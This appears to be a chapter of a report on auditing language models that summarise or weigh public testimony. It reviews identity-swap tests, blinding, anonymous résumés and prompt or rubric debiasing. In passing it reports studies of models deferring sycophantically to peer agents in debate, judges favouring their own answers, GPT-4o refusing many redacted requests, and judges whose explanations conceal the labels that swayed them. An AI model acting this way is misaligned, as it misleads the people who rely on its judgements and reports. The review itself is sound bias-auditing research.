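### Discounts on a group's views

A swap can also miss a bias in texts that it leaves intact. Suppose 1,000 people write to a railway company, 100 of them wheelchair users. The gap between the train and the platform comes up in 60 of the wheelchair users' letters and in 9 of the other 900. A system gives half weight to every letter about the gap and full weight to every other letter, and it never looks at the signatures. Changing a signature therefore has no effect on any letter. Yet wheelchair users' letters have an average weight of

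0.60 × 0.5 + 0.40 × 1 = 0.70,

and everyone else's have an average weight of

0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 1 = 0.995.

More generally, if m(v) is the weight the system gives to view v, and P(v | g) is the share of group g's letters that express it, the group's average weight is the sum of P(v | g) × m(v) over all views. An identity swap changes the group named in the signature but keeps the view, so m(v) stays the same and the swap effect is zero.

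The low average does not prove an injustice, because some common complaints deserve little weight. If the system learned to discount complaints about the gap because people had long ignored those who made them, prejudice has shaped the result even without the system considering who the individual writer is. This may come closer to hermeneutical injustice, the other main form in Fricker's book, in which people cannot make an experience understood because the shared concepts for it are missing.

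Evidence suggests that language models underrepresent uncommon views in their summaries. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) introduces DeliberationBank, a collection of opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy. The researchers recruited 300 Americans to answer each question. Five models wrote 750 summaries of these opinions. Another 4,500 people each wrote their own opinion and rated how well one summary represented it. The researchers used these ratings to train DeliberationJudge, a small model that scores, from 0 to 1, how well a summary represents a given opinion.

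To study minority opinions, the researchers put each of two of the questions, on tariffs and on how AI changes people's lives, to 1,000 new participants. They also asked every participant whether their opinion differed from that of most people in the United States. Every model's summaries of all 1,000 answers represented the people who said yes less well than the rest. The difference reached 0.08 on tariffs and was about 0.02 on AI.

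People can be wrong about how unusual they are, so the researchers also looked for opinions that were unusual in meaning. They converted each opinion to a list of numbers, measured how isolated it was from similar opinions, and took roughly the most isolated tenth within each stance or topic. One participant thought that tariffs help to restart conversations about race, and another used AI for advice on fermenting kombucha. The average gap between these opinions and the rest was 0.03 on tariffs and 0.04 on AI. Randomly chosen groups of the same size differed from the rest by only 0.001 to 0.002, so group size does not explain the result.

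These gaps are large for this scale, since the best and worst of the 18 models in the main comparison differ by 0.05 to 0.1 on most measures. The two ways of finding minority opinions also picked out mostly different people, and fewer than one in ten of the opinions selected by either method were selected by both.

The scores depend on DeliberationJudge, whose correlation with human ratings is about 0.48. That is much better than the next-best model's 0.20 or so, but the judge could still be biased. It may give low scores to unusual or vague opinions even when a summary covers them. One participant who felt in the minority wrote only that more data was needed before judging the tariffs, and a reader might struggle to say whether any summary represented that. To find out whether the judge is biased, researchers could ask people to write summaries that deliberately include the unusual opinions,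 then check whether the gap in the judge's scores disappears.

"Minority" in this study means an uncommon opinion, not a social group, and the comparisons do not separate participants by race, gender or class. The results therefore support only part of the argument about groups. In the railway example, 69 of the 1,000 letters mention the gap, and 60 of those 69 come from wheelchair users. A summariser that drops uncommon points would therefore omit a point made mostly by wheelchair users. An auditor needs data on who holds which view to know whether the same happens in a real consultation.

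### Whether race or sex can be varied alone

So far, identity and content have been hard to separate only in particular texts. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking About Detecting Racial Discrimination*, makes a more general objection. The title refers to a 1984 television sketch in which Murphy, made up as a white man, gets money from a bank without any paperwork. The sketch treats race as something a person can change by changing his appearance.

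Much research on discrimination makes a similar assumption. Researchers imagine two people who are alike in everything except race and attribute any difference in treatment to race. *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* (2023) quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who says the central question in an employment discrimination case is whether the employer would have acted the same way if the employee had been of a different race and "everything else had been the same".

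Kohler-Hausmann argues that social meanings and practices are part of what a racial category is. If researchers hold all of them constant, the only thing left to vary is something like skin colour, and skin colour without its social meaning is not what people respond to when they discriminate. She thinks this problem is deeper than the one many critics have raised, that the experiment is impossible because nobody can change a person's race.

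Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got To Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, extend the argument to sex by comparing it with religion. Being Catholic consists of certain beliefs and practices, so it is not a separate cause of them. Machine-learning researchers nevertheless draw diagrams with an arrow from an applicant's sex to the university department she applies to. The method lets them remove that arrow and leave the rest unchanged, which implies that sex would mean the same thing in a society where it had no bearing on what people study. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this. As *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) explains, they propose diagrams that show which practices and beliefs make up a category, so that people can debate which of those practices are discriminatory.

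The objection also applies to jobs. To vary only a street vendor's status, a tester would have to hold constant the outdoor work, the low income and the dealings with inspectors, and it is hard to say what "street vendor" would then mean.

Kohler-Hausmann also argues that no measured effect could establish discrimination by itself. "Discrimination" is a thick ethical concept, meaning that, like "cruel", it both describes an action and evaluates it. Applying it requires an account of what the category is and a moral theory of what fairness demands in the setting. An auditor can accept this and still run the audit, because interpreting a swap effect already requires a judgement about which differences are warranted.

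In *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, the political scientists Sen and Wasow (2016) agree that race is a social construction but treat it as a collection of elements, some of which researchers can vary separately. *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks' featured on Vox* (Wasow, 2015) reprints a passage from the news site that names skin colour, neighbourhood, language and socioeconomic status as examples. Sen and Wasow recommend two kinds of study. One exposes people to a racial cue and measures their response, as a signature swap does with a model. The other compares members of the same group who differ in one changeable element. An auditor could do this by comparing letters by Black writers who use AAVE with letters by Black writers who do not.

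In a blog post on their argument, *When Your Epistemology Won't Cooperate with Reality* (2014), the political scientist Tom Pepinsky endorses dividing race into elements but suspects that such studies vary the conditions in which people encounter race rather than race itself or its elements. As with names and dialect, the effects of the separate elements also don't necessarily add up to the effect of the whole.

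Auditors can instead avoid claims about race itself. In *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, Greiner and Rubin (2011) recommend studying perceptions of a trait rather than the trait. The "treatment" then has a clear time, which is when the decision-maker perceives the person's race. In an audit, this is when the model receives the signature. The letter already exists by then, so the tester can legitimately hold its words fixed even though the writer's life shaped them. Garg and colleagues answer Kohler-Hausmann similarly, saying that they change words in a text and not people's identities.

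This answer works for ordinary signature swaps, which measure only the response to a signal. *Causal Agnosticism about Race* recommends withholding judgement on whether race is a cause, and an auditor who reports only the effect of a signal can follow that recommendation.

Measuring only the effect of an identity signal supports a narrower conclusion. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024) observe that researchers commonly equate the effect of perceived race with discriminatory treatment, which gives their studies great influence in court. A signal's effect does not establish that the two are equivalent. Measuring that effect also does not help when the signature changes the meaning of the letter. If "we" refers to a tribe in one version and to a property company in the other, the effect of the signal includes the effect of the different claim, and no statistical adjustment will separate them.

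### Other tests for entangled testimony

The simplest precaution is to have people check the pairs. Each reader sees one version and lists the claims it makes, and the tester compares the lists. If readers who know AAVE report that the inspector closes the gate early every day and readers of the other version report that he did so once, the pair is unusable. A second group can rate how likely the claims are under each signature, which would catch the florist with two hundred boilers. But these ratings may reflect the same prejudice that the audit is meant to detect. Discarding the pairs that fail also means again losing the testimony that depends most on identity.

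A partial swap keeps more of the testimony's content. The tester can retain "as a wheelchair user, I cannot enter this station" and change only the name, to see whether a model treats a Hispanic wheelchair user differently from a white one. Some swaps require changing several words together. Garg and colleagues give the example of "Christians go to church" and "Jews go to temple", and *Counterfactual Multi-Token Fairness in Text Classification* (2022) develops a method for replacing several identity words at once.

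A partial swap doesn't test the effect of whatever the tester holds constant, in this case the disability. Choosing what to vary is also partly a moral decision about which effects of identity are acceptable. In a formal version of the idea, called path-specific effects, the researcher changes race in a causal diagram, traces the effects along each path and permits only those along paths judged fair. Phenomenal World (2019) suggests that this might in theory meet Kohler-Hausmann's challenge. However, *Beneath every application of causal inference to ML lies a ridiculously hard social science problem* points out that these methods assume the researcher already knows the diagram.

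Another design adds a true label or withholds it, so the label never contradicts the text. In *Whose Story Gets Told?*, Subbiah, Mian and colleagues (2026) gave three small open models 154 interviews in which Black and white Americans described the chapters of their lives. The models summarised each interview and listed the person's core values, once with no label and once with a sentence stating the interviewee's actual race and gender. With the label, all three models listed self-awareness or personal growth less often for Black men. One of them, Llama 3.1 8B, listed hard work more often for white men and less often for white women.

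Because each person's story stays the same, the label must have caused these changes. Comparisons between groups are less reliable, since the groups told different stories and a label may affect some stories more than others. The design also cannot measure how a model responds to identity that is already evident in the interview, as it often would be when someone talks about growing up.

Instead of swapping identities, auditors can compare credibility with reliability, as Quaresmini and colleagues propose, by having someone verify the facts independently. Suppose surveyors visit the stations that people complained about and confirm 90 of 100 claims by wheelchair users and 90 of 100 by cyclists. If the system's report treats 60 of the wheelchair users' claims as established and 85 of the cyclists', it has given wheelchair users less credibility than their accuracy warrants. The comparison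 does not explain the gap, though, because the two groups' letters may also differ in length, subject or style. It also works only for claims that can be checked afterwards. A surveyor can measure a step but cannot verify that a guard was contemptuous, and official records are often missing for the experiences that people most need to report.

When nobody can check the facts, an auditor can still check whether a summary preserves what each person claimed. *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (Cunningham, Cross and Greene, 2025) did this for 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates. Five models summarised the debates. Another model then reconstructed what each summary attributed to each speaker, and the researchers compared the reconstructions with the original speeches.

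An invented debate about spending on doughnuts illustrates the advantage of scoring similarity speaker by speaker. Reversing two speakers' positions lowers an ordinary similarity score only from 0.79 to 0.72, but lowers the speaker-by-speaker score from 0.77 to 0.50. The new score is still crude, because a legitimate paraphrase gets 0.56, only slightly more than the reversal.

In the real debates, most models represented speakers in the middle of a debate less accurately than those at the start or end. Speakers of languages other than English also fared worse, and left-of-centre parties fared better. Because every speech keeps its own speaker, these comparisons can be made even when identity and content cannot be separated, but the causes of the differences remain uncertain. The language gap persisted when the models worked from official English translations. Cunningham and colleagues suggest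 that the translations may have lost information and the scoring software may handle less common languages poorly.

A similarity score can also miss an omission that would be obvious to someone who has lived through the events. A wheelchair user would notice at once if a summary turned "cannot enter" into "has some difficulty entering". Participants in *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* judged summaries against their own opinions. An agency could similarly ask wheelchair users to read a sample of letters and mark what the summary had lost.

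Subbiah and colleagues did something close to this with three psychology researchers, who read eight interviews in full. The researchers found that the models' summaries glossed over painful events. Summaries of one interview consistently left out a brother's death, and a woman's account of childhood sexual abuse was missing from the summaries of hers. The researchers knew the interviews well from their own work, but that is different from having had a similar experience. Pairs of readers gave exactly the same rating only 58 percent of the time.

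People who share an experience will also disagree. A wheelchair user who travels with an assistant may be able to use a station that another wheelchair user cannot enter, so a panel of two or three could repeat the problem by overlooking the less common case. Panel members may also have a stake in the decision and overstate what a summary has lost. Readers without that stake could check whether each point the panel calls missing appears in the letters, but they would still need the panel to explain why it matters.

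## Hiding the speaker's identity as a remedy

If a signature changes how much weight a system gives a text, the obvious remedy is blinding, or removing the signature before the system reads the text. Blinding takes little effort and needs no access to the inside of the model. If two versions of a text become identical once blinded, any remaining difference in how much weight they get comes from ordinary variation between runs. But other clues to the author can still affect the weight, and the hidden information may have been relevant.

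### What each form of blinding removes

In the simplest form, an agency sends the model the body of each comment without the metadata fields for name, email address and organisation. But a letter that ends "Sincerely, Mary Miller" still contains her name. Redaction deletes or replaces such references in the text, as Kim and colleagues did before they added their own signatures. Style rewriting goes further, usually by having another language model put everyone's comments into similar prose.

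| Form | Swap effects it removes by construction | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping metadata | Effects of names and organisations held in separate fields | Every clue in the text |
| Redaction | Effects of each name, job or group that the redactor finds | Dialect, style, subject and views |
| Style rewriting | None for certain, though it may weaken effects of dialect | Subject, views and any bias in the rewriter |

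None of these forms stops a system from discounting views that are common in one group. The railway company's system in the earlier example never used signatures, so hiding them would not help the wheelchair users.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested redaction on Japanese résumés. On a scale from 1 to 10, the five models scored the same résumé 0.16 points higher on average under a woman's name than under a man's. A privacy filter that replaced the names with a placeholder removed nearly all of that advantage. Because the two versions differed only in the name, this result was inevitable once the filter caught the names. The paper cites evidence that other details, such as hobbies and references to languages, can still introduce bias after redaction.

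The filter also led GPT-4o to refuse 42 percent of the redacted requests, which the researchers attribute to a clash with the model's own content safety filter. A public-comment system that skipped every letter its model refused to process would give those letters no weight.

Even when a model responds, redaction can make its answers less useful. In *LLM-Redactor* (2026), a small model answered 50 requests containing personal details, once as written and once with placeholders replacing those details, and a judge model preferred the answer to the unredacted request in 78 percent of cases. Those requests asked for help, though, and did not involve weighing anyone's testimony.

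### Debates between copies of one model

Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested blinding in much more detail in *When Identity Skews Debate*, but without human speakers. They studied multi-agent debate, in which several AI agents answer the same question, read one another's answers, revise their own and then vote. They asked whether an agent treats an answer differently depending on whether the prompt labels it as the agent's own or another agent's. The only identities tested were "self" and "peer", not gender, race, occupation or any other social group, so the results are not evidence of prejudice against people.

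In the main experiment, five copies of one model debate, and each copy sees the answer of one peer. Choi and colleagues look only at cases where the two answers differ. Conformity is the share of these cases in which the agent switches to its peer's answer, and obstinacy is the share in which it keeps its own. They need not add up to 1, because the agent can also choose a third answer. The gap between them is

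Δ = conformity − obstinacy.

A positive gap does not prove that the labels matter, since the agent may simply find the peer's answer more plausible. To separate the two influences, the researchers represent an agent's beliefs as an amount of support, α, for each possible answer. On reading the two answers, the agent adds a weight w(self) to the support for its own and w(peer) to the support for its peer's. It then picks each answer with a probability proportional to its support. This gives

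Δ = [α(peer) − α(self)] / T + [w(peer) − w(self)] / T,

where T is the total support for all answers after the update. The first term is the belief difference, which reflects what the agent already thought of the two answers. The second is the identity-weight difference, which reflects only the labels.

Suppose an agent starts with 5 units of support for its own answer, 3 for its peer's and none for any other. If it adds 1 unit to its own answer and 5 to its peer's, it switches with probability 8/14 and stays with probability 6/14, so the gap is 0.14. If it adds 3 units to each, the probabilities are reversed and the gap is −0.14. The labels make the agent more likely to switch than to stay, even though it started with more support for its own answer.

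Choi and colleagues remove the labels by listing both answers in random order as the opinions of unspecified agents. They define the identity bias coefficient, about 0.29 in this example, as the gap with labels minus the gap without them. A positive coefficient means the labels shift the agent towards the peer's answer, which the researchers call sycophancy, and a negative one means they shift it towards its own.

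The experiment tested five open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on four sets of questions covering graduate-level science, professional medicine, sentence completion and school mathematics. The coefficient was positive in 18 of the 20 combinations of model and question set, and both exceptions came from Mistral 7B. The table shows some of the results.

| Model and questions | Gap with labels | Gap without labels | Coefficient |
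|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 32B, medicine | 0.608 | 0.024 | 0.584 |
| Qwen 7B, sentence completion | 0.507 | −0.032 | 0.539 |
| GPT-OSS 20B, mathematics | 0.190 | 0.111 | 0.079 |
| Llama 8B, medicine | 0.151 | −0.157 | 0.307 |
| Mistral 7B, mathematics | −0.302 | −0.157 | −0.145 |

With identity labels, Qwen 32B switched to its peer's answer in 80 percent of disagreements about medicine and kept its own in 19 percent. Without the labels, it switched in 51 percent and kept its own answer in 49 percent.

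Blinding also reduced those agents' harmful changes of answer more than their helpful ones. For Qwen 32B on medical questions, the rate at which an agent ended up with a wrong answer when it had been right and its peer wrong fell by 64.3 percent, while the rate at which it corrected itself when it had been wrong and its peer right fell by only 14.9 percent. The first rate generally fell by more than the second in the other cases too.

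Even so, accuracy in the final vote hardly changed in the three models for which the researchers report it. One likely reason is that when two agents defer to each other, they swap answers and the vote stays the same. Blinding also gives the agents no new evidence about which answer is right.

### Gaps that remained without labels

Among identical agents, the belief difference should average zero, because either agent could equally well have given either answer. The whole gap should therefore be close to zero without labels. But in four of the 20 combinations, the gap was further from zero without labels than with them, though sometimes only slightly.

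An agent that reads two unlabelled answers from copies of the same model, in random order, cannot tell which answer was its own. The remaining gaps must therefore come from chance or from some detail of the experiment, and Choi and colleagues give no margins of error that would help to decide between the two. The gaps also affect the coefficient. For Llama 8B on medicine, about half of the coefficient of 0.307 comes from a gap that should have been zero.

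The coefficient rose in a second round of debate, when agents were building on answers that the labels had already influenced. The paper also claims that the bias can compound as the number of peers grows, but in its own experiment, the coefficient fell on every set of questions when Qwen 7B agents faced four dissenting peers instead of one.

In an appendix, Choi and colleagues considered whether blinding prevents agents from learning from an expert. They gave copies of Qwen 7B different roles and measured how often other agents switched to the answers of a "Doctor" and an "Assistant" on medical questions. Blinding lowered the rate from 52 to 35 percent for the doctor and from 64 to 43 percent for the assistant, a drop of about a third for each.

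This doesn't show that blinding is harmless when a group includes a real expert. The doctor and the assistant were the same model with different instructions, and each answered about 80 percent of the questions correctly. The standard debate prompt also describes a peer only as another agent, so the others may not have known which one was the doctor. The samples may also have been tiny, because the published rates exactly match 12 and 8 cases out of 23 for the doctor and 9 and 6 out of 14 for the assistant. Choi and colleagues recommend testing larger and more realistic differences in expertise.

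### Losing relevant expertise

When all the agents are copies of one model, the labels "self" and "peer" say nothing about who is more likely to be right. A person's job or experience often does. Suppose an engineer reports that a footbridge has a cracked beam and two passers-by report that it is sound. The engineer is right 90 percent of the time about such things and each passer-by 60 percent, their errors are independent, and a crack was as likely as not beforehand. By Bayes' rule, the odds of a crack are

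9 / (1.5 × 1.5) = 4,

which is a probability of 80 percent. A blinded system can at best treat all three as average witnesses who are right 70 percent of the time. It then puts the probability of a crack at about 30 percent and sides with the passers-by.

*Epistemic Blinding* (2026), which proposes hiding names from models that analyse data, suggests blinding a model whenever one would blind a human analyst doing the same task. It recommends this for ranking or scoring items on the evidence supplied, and advises against it when the task depends on what the model already knows. It also warns that some names carry information. The ending "-mab", for instance, marks a drug as a monoclonal antibody, so replacing the drug's name with a code hides how the drug works. Likewise, deleting "bridge engineer" to hide a writer's status also removes evidence of relevant knowledge.

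### Models that guess the author

Redaction also fails if the model can work out who wrote the text, as GPT-4o-mini did for six of the ten papers in Howell and colleagues' audit. Gloire and Mitra tested this on a larger scale in *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026). They drew on more than 12,000 papers and gave models only the title and abstract of each, with a list of five possible authors. Qwen2.5-72B ranked the true author first 42 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing.

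Twenty researchers who tried the same task with five papers each were right only 11 percent of the time. That is well below chance, so random guessing is a better benchmark for the model than the human score, although Gloire and Mitra stress that the model did nearly four times as well as people.

The model's performance depended heavily on the other four names. Gloire and Mitra also made a shortlist for each paper, adding the candidates the model rated most likely until its combined confidence in them reached 50 percent. The chance that a random shortlist includes the true author is proportional to its length, so a list of two of the five names would include the author 40 percent of the time.

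| Source of the other four names | Average shortlist | Model's shortlist includes the author | Random shortlist of that length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated fields | 1.82 names | 84.1% | 36.4% |
| Same field, from Semantic Scholar | 1.95 names | 61.6% | 39.0% |
| Same field, from OpenAlex | 2.78 names | 51.5% | 55.6% |

The model's shortlists were no better than random when the other candidates were the researchers in OpenAlex, a research database, whose work was most like the true author's. This suggests that the model mostly matched topics to people and could barely recognize an individual author's way of framing a problem. Topic alone could still identify an author in a field with few specialists. Junior authors made the shortlist in about 52 percent of cases, compared with 54 percent for senior authors, so being less well known gave them little protection once they were among the candidates.

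The models in this test date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at identifying authors. For most public comments, though, the model will have no information about the author. The greater risk is that it will infer the writer's class or ethnicity from the prose. In Hofmann and colleagues' experiments, dialect changed models' judgements of people even though the prompts mentioned neither race nor dialect.

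### Rewriting the style

Recent tests of style rewriting mostly concern self-preference, a judge model's tendency to favour its own answers. In *Beyond the Surface* (2025), researchers rewrote answers in a humorous style meant to preserve their content. The self-preference score fell from 8.4 to 5.9 percent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 2.0 to 1.2 percent for Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers suggest that the content of the answers may explain some of the remaining self-preference.

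Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, found that replacing a few words with synonyms reduced an AI judge's preference for its own answers, but that the preference rose again when they removed differences in style more completely. This may be because the judge then decides more on content, and its own answers contain what it would score as correct. A system that reads public comments could likewise keep favouring one group's views even after the comments are rewritten to sound alike.

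Rewriting a text can hide its author better than it removes bias. In *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent*, Zhang and Zhang (2026) had a model explain how it had identified who wrote news articles, then used that explanation to guide a rewrite. They report that this made the writers harder to identify while preserving the meaning of the text.

It may be easier to preserve the meaning of a news article than that of personal testimony. Suppose a warehouse worker writes, "They had us out on that dock in August like we weren't even people." A rewriter might produce "Workers experienced inadequate heat protection during the summer." The new sentence keeps the complaint about heat but loses the month, the place and the accusation of contempt. Like the redacted letter about dialysis, it no longer reads as a first-hand account. The rewriter also reads the original prose,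 so if it rewrites some dialects less carefully, unequal treatment begins before the supposedly blind evaluation does.

### The French trial of anonymous résumés

Even when blinding works as intended, it can harm the people it was meant to help. France passed a law in 2006 that required larger firms to recruit from anonymous résumés, but the government never enforced it and instead ran a voluntary trial in 2009 and 2010. *Unintended Effects of Anonymous Résumés* (Behaghel, Crépon and Le Barbanchon, 2015) found that participating firms were less likely to interview and hire minority candidates when the résumés were anonymous.

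J-PAL's *Discrimination in Hiring and Anonymous CVs in France (CV Anonymes)*, a summary by a research network that specialises in randomised trials, describes a trial in which the public employment service chose suitable applicants for each vacancy. It then randomly sent the firm either their ordinary résumés or versions without names, addresses, photographs, ages and other personal details. The trial classed immigrants, children of immigrants and residents of deprived neighbourhoods as minority candidates. With ordinary résumés, they were 2.4 percentage points less likely than other candidates to get an interview. Anonymous résumés widened that gap to 13 points and increased the gap in hiring by 3.7 points.

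The researchers attribute the result to which firms volunteered. Of the firms invited, 62 percent joined. J-PAL's *Unintended effects of anonymous resumes* reports that these firms were twice as likely as the others to interview minority candidates when they could see who was applying. Anonymity prevented them from favouring those candidates.

These firms also appear to have made allowances for gaps in minority candidates' work histories. Such gaps were more common among these candidates, many of whom faced worse job prospects to begin with. When the résumé did not reveal a candidate's background, the firm had no reason to make an allowance.

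An invented example shows how this can reverse a result. Suppose half of minority applicants and a fifth of other applicants have a gap in their work history. A firm deducts 10 points for a gap, but only 2 if it knows the applicant belongs to a minority. With names visible, minority applicants lose an average of 1 point and others lose 2. Hiding the names raises the average loss for minority applicants to 5 points and leaves it at 2 for others.

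The French government dropped the policy in 2015. J-PAL cautions that a compulsory scheme could have different effects, because it would also cover firms less inclined to hire minority candidates.

Hiding identity from a language model can have similar effects. Gao and colleagues found that most of the recent models they tested favoured applicants with Black names, so hiding the names would remove that advantage. The effect on fairness depends on whether the advantage was making up for something else in the application, such as an interrupted career.

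A model might also make allowances for a writer's circumstances, but an auditor shouldn't assume it does. When Kondapally and colleagues told models which tweets were in African American Vernacular English, the models' ratings of the two dialects moved further apart.

An identity swap cannot detect the harm found in France, because it uses the same text for both groups. To detect it, auditors need to run each group's real texts both with and without their true signatures. The University of Zurich similarly advises users to ask a model a question both with and without the source. If the gap between groups widens without the signatures, the signatures were helping the group that now does worse.

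### Which contributions to blind

Blinding suits arguments best, because a system can score an argument without the speaker's name, job or affiliation, though it may need separate evidence for any factual premises. Rewriting the text to hide the speaker's style is harder to justify, because it can damage the argument the system is supposed to assess.

People outside an agency would need some assurance that the scoring was blind. *Who Verifies the Benchmark?* (2026) proposes a method for judging answers written by AI models. Each judge first publishes a code computed from its score and a secret random number. The judge then learns who wrote the answer, and afterwards reveals the score and the number so that anyone can check them against the code. This proves that the judge did not change its score after learning who the author was, but the judge could still have guessed the author before scoring.

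In the accompanying pilot, seven models judged answers to 58 questions. Revealing which model had written an answer shifted scores significantly on geopolitically sensitive questions but negligibly on factual ones. Blinding may therefore matter most for contested subjects, which are common in public consultations. It is still rare in healthcare, where models often act as judges. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (2026) found that only 4 of 49 studies hid which model had written the text being judged.

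Blinding also suits preferences when everyone's view is supposed to count equally. The agency should remove duplicate submissions before hiding names, because it may need the names to tell whether one person has written ten times. If some people have a larger stake in the decision, the agency can tell the system why, such as "lives beside the proposed road", without giving their names.

When a model summarizes letters one at a time, an agency can withhold the signature from the model and add it to the finished summary. The signature then cannot affect the wording, and the official still learns who wrote the letter. This only works if the letter makes sense without references to the writer's identity, and much personal testimony does not.

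Reports of fact, such as the one about the footbridge, are least suited to full blinding. An agency can hide the engineer's name, gender and address while telling the system that a licensed engineer inspected the bridge last month. Someone has to verify that description, and the agency also has to check whether the model gives the word "engineer" more weight than the expertise warrants.

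## Correcting the weights while identity stays visible

When an agency tells a model that a licensed engineer inspected a bridge, it wants the model to take into account the engineer's expertise and nothing else the job title suggests. The easiest way to attempt this is to ask for it in the prompt.

### Instructions and scoring rubrics

Howell and colleagues advise against relying on fairness instructions and cite two studies of selection decisions. In one, the hiring study by Karvonen and Marks, racial gaps appeared despite such instructions when the prompt described a real company, and the gap reached 11 percentage points for Mistral Small 24B. That figure averages results from four instructions, which ranged from a short reminder of discrimination law to a detailed statement of fairness principles. The gap varied with the wording, and was up to 15 points for the worst combination of model,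 context and instruction.

In the other study, *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, Nguyen and Tan (2025) asked two small models, Gemma 2B and LLaMA 3.2 3B, to accept or reject invented applicants with Asian, Black, Latino or white names. Their bias score is the standard deviation of the four yes-or-no decisions for each set of qualifications, averaged across all sets and multiplied by 100. It runs from 0, when names make no difference, to 50. The table shows the hiring results after they added a sentence to the prompt.

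| Added sentence | Gemma bias score | Gemma acceptance rate | LLaMA bias score | LLaMA acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 | 64% | 26.8 | Baseline |
| Do not discriminate | 20.3 | Down 20 points | 1.8 | Up 30 points |
| Do not discriminate, as it is illegal and unethical | 20.6 | Down 36 points | 1.3 | Up 30 points |
| It is very important that race does not influence this | 0 | Down 64 points | 0.6 | Up 30 points |

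The first two sentences more than doubled Gemma's bias score. The third reduced it to zero because Gemma then rejected everyone, while LLaMA's scores fell because it accepted nearly everyone. Neither model was still choosing between applicants, but an audit that measured only the swap effect would have passed both.

Larger and newer models may follow such instructions better. Yin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Can Debias Itself*, tested this with fake authority instead of social identity. For each of 500 questions, models chose between a wrong answer that cited invented studies and institutions and a right answer that cited nothing. Claude Opus 4.6 chose the right answer 78.8 percent of the time with an ordinary prompt and 90.6 percent when the prompt warned it about this bias. Gemma 4 26B improved from 51.0 to 74.8 percent. Having Claude review its verdict for bias afterwards helped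 less, raising its accuracy to 84.4 percent.

However, the citations in this test always accompany the wrong answer, so a model that marked down everyone who cited a source would get a perfect score. To find out whether the warning also makes models discount real expertise, the researchers would need an equal number of pairs where the answer with citations is right.

A scoring rubric is a more detailed instruction that lists what to assess and often what to ignore. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) tested five rubrics of increasing strictness on GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4-Flash. When two answers had the same content and only one displayed its sources, GPT-5.5 preferred the one with sources in 85.8 percent of comparisons under the mildest rubric, but stricter rubrics removed that preference.

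The stricter rubrics also hid real differences in quality. In 100 further pairs, both answers reached the right conclusion, but one cited sources and omitted or weakened a step in its reasoning. Two annotators agreed that the complete answer was better in 91 of the pairs. Under the second-strictest rubric, which told models to put correctness first, Claude chose the complete answer in only 71.5 percent of comparisons and DeepSeek in 79.0 percent, and both called the rest ties. Under the strictest rubric, a stress test that pushed models towards ties, GPT-5.5 chose the complete answer in 2 percent. A system that scores public comments could similarly pass an identity-swap audit because it no longer distinguishes strong letters from weak ones.

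Rubrics often ask for written reasons, but these are a poor check on whether the model followed the rubric. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) labeled the writers of paired texts with terms such as "educated" and "uneducated", then swapped the labels. Verdicts shifted in six older models, whose explanations almost never mentioned most of the labels. Mentioning a label did not stop it from affecting the verdict. When the labels gave the texts' dates, Qwen3 mentioned them in 57 percent of its explanations on factual questions, yet swapping the dates moved its choices by 32 percentage points.

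### Averaging over swaps

Instead of asking a model to ignore the signature, a system can give every letter the same set of signatures. It removes the real signature, scores the text under K identities and uses the mean:

m(t) = [w(t, a₁) + w(t, a₂) + … + w(t, a_K)] / K.

The formula doesn't include the real author, so a letter gets the same score whoever signed it, and the swap effect is m(t) − m(t) = 0. In the earlier four-text example, text 1 scored 70 under identity A and 66 under identity B. With averaging, it scores 68 whether A or B sent it.

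The guarantee covers only the signals that the system replaces. If it varies names and jobs, the writer's dialect still reaches the model in every version. The method also requires numerical outputs, because it averages them. It can't average 32 summaries, and having a model merge them would add another step that might be biased.

The cost grows in proportion to K. With the 32 signatures that Kim and colleagues used, a docket of 10,000 comments would need 320,000 requests. A system could save money by drawing a few signatures at random for each letter, but the scores would then depend partly on which signatures were drawn. If signatures shift a letter's score with a standard deviation of 3 points, the mean score over nine random signatures still has a standard deviation of 1 point. Using the same signatures for every letter avoids this random variation.

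Withholding the signature also reduces the swap effect to zero, and it takes only one request. Averaging is therefore worth the extra requests mainly when a model behaves oddly without a signature, as GPT-4o did when it refused many redacted résumés.

Averaging also removes warranted differences. Suppose a model correctly gives a report about a hospital ward a probability of 0.8 when it comes from a nurse who works there and 0.6 when it comes from a visitor. Averaging over the two identities gives both reports 0.7, so the nurse has a credibility deficit of 0.1 and the visitor an excess of 0.1. The error is larger when a text makes sense from only one kind of speaker. Averaging the claim of the heating engineer who has inspected two hundred boilers with the same claim from a florist would lower its probability from 0.99 to 0.54.

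A partial average avoids both problems. The system keeps the real job j and averages only over names:

m(t, j) = [w(t, n₁, j) + … + w(t, n_K, j)] / K.

This removes the effect of the name but leaves the whole effect of the job, including any part that comes from prejudice about status.

### Training on swapped pairs

Developers can instead change the model so that it responds less to identity. In counterfactual data augmentation, they copy each training example, change the identity in the copy and keep the correct answer. Suppose a model learns to recognise substantive comments from 500 letters signed by analysts and 500 signed by vendors, and people labelled 350 of the analysts' letters and 250 of the vendors' letters substantive. The signer's job predicts the label, so the model can learn to use it. After the developers add a copy of every letter with the other job in the signature, each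 job appears on 1,000 letters, 600 of them labelled substantive, and the job no longer predicts the label.

The labels may be unfair, though. Vendors write most of the complaints about permit inspectors. If the people who labelled the letters undervalued those complaints, the copies carry the same low labels. The model can still learn to discount that subject, and swapping signatures will not reveal it.

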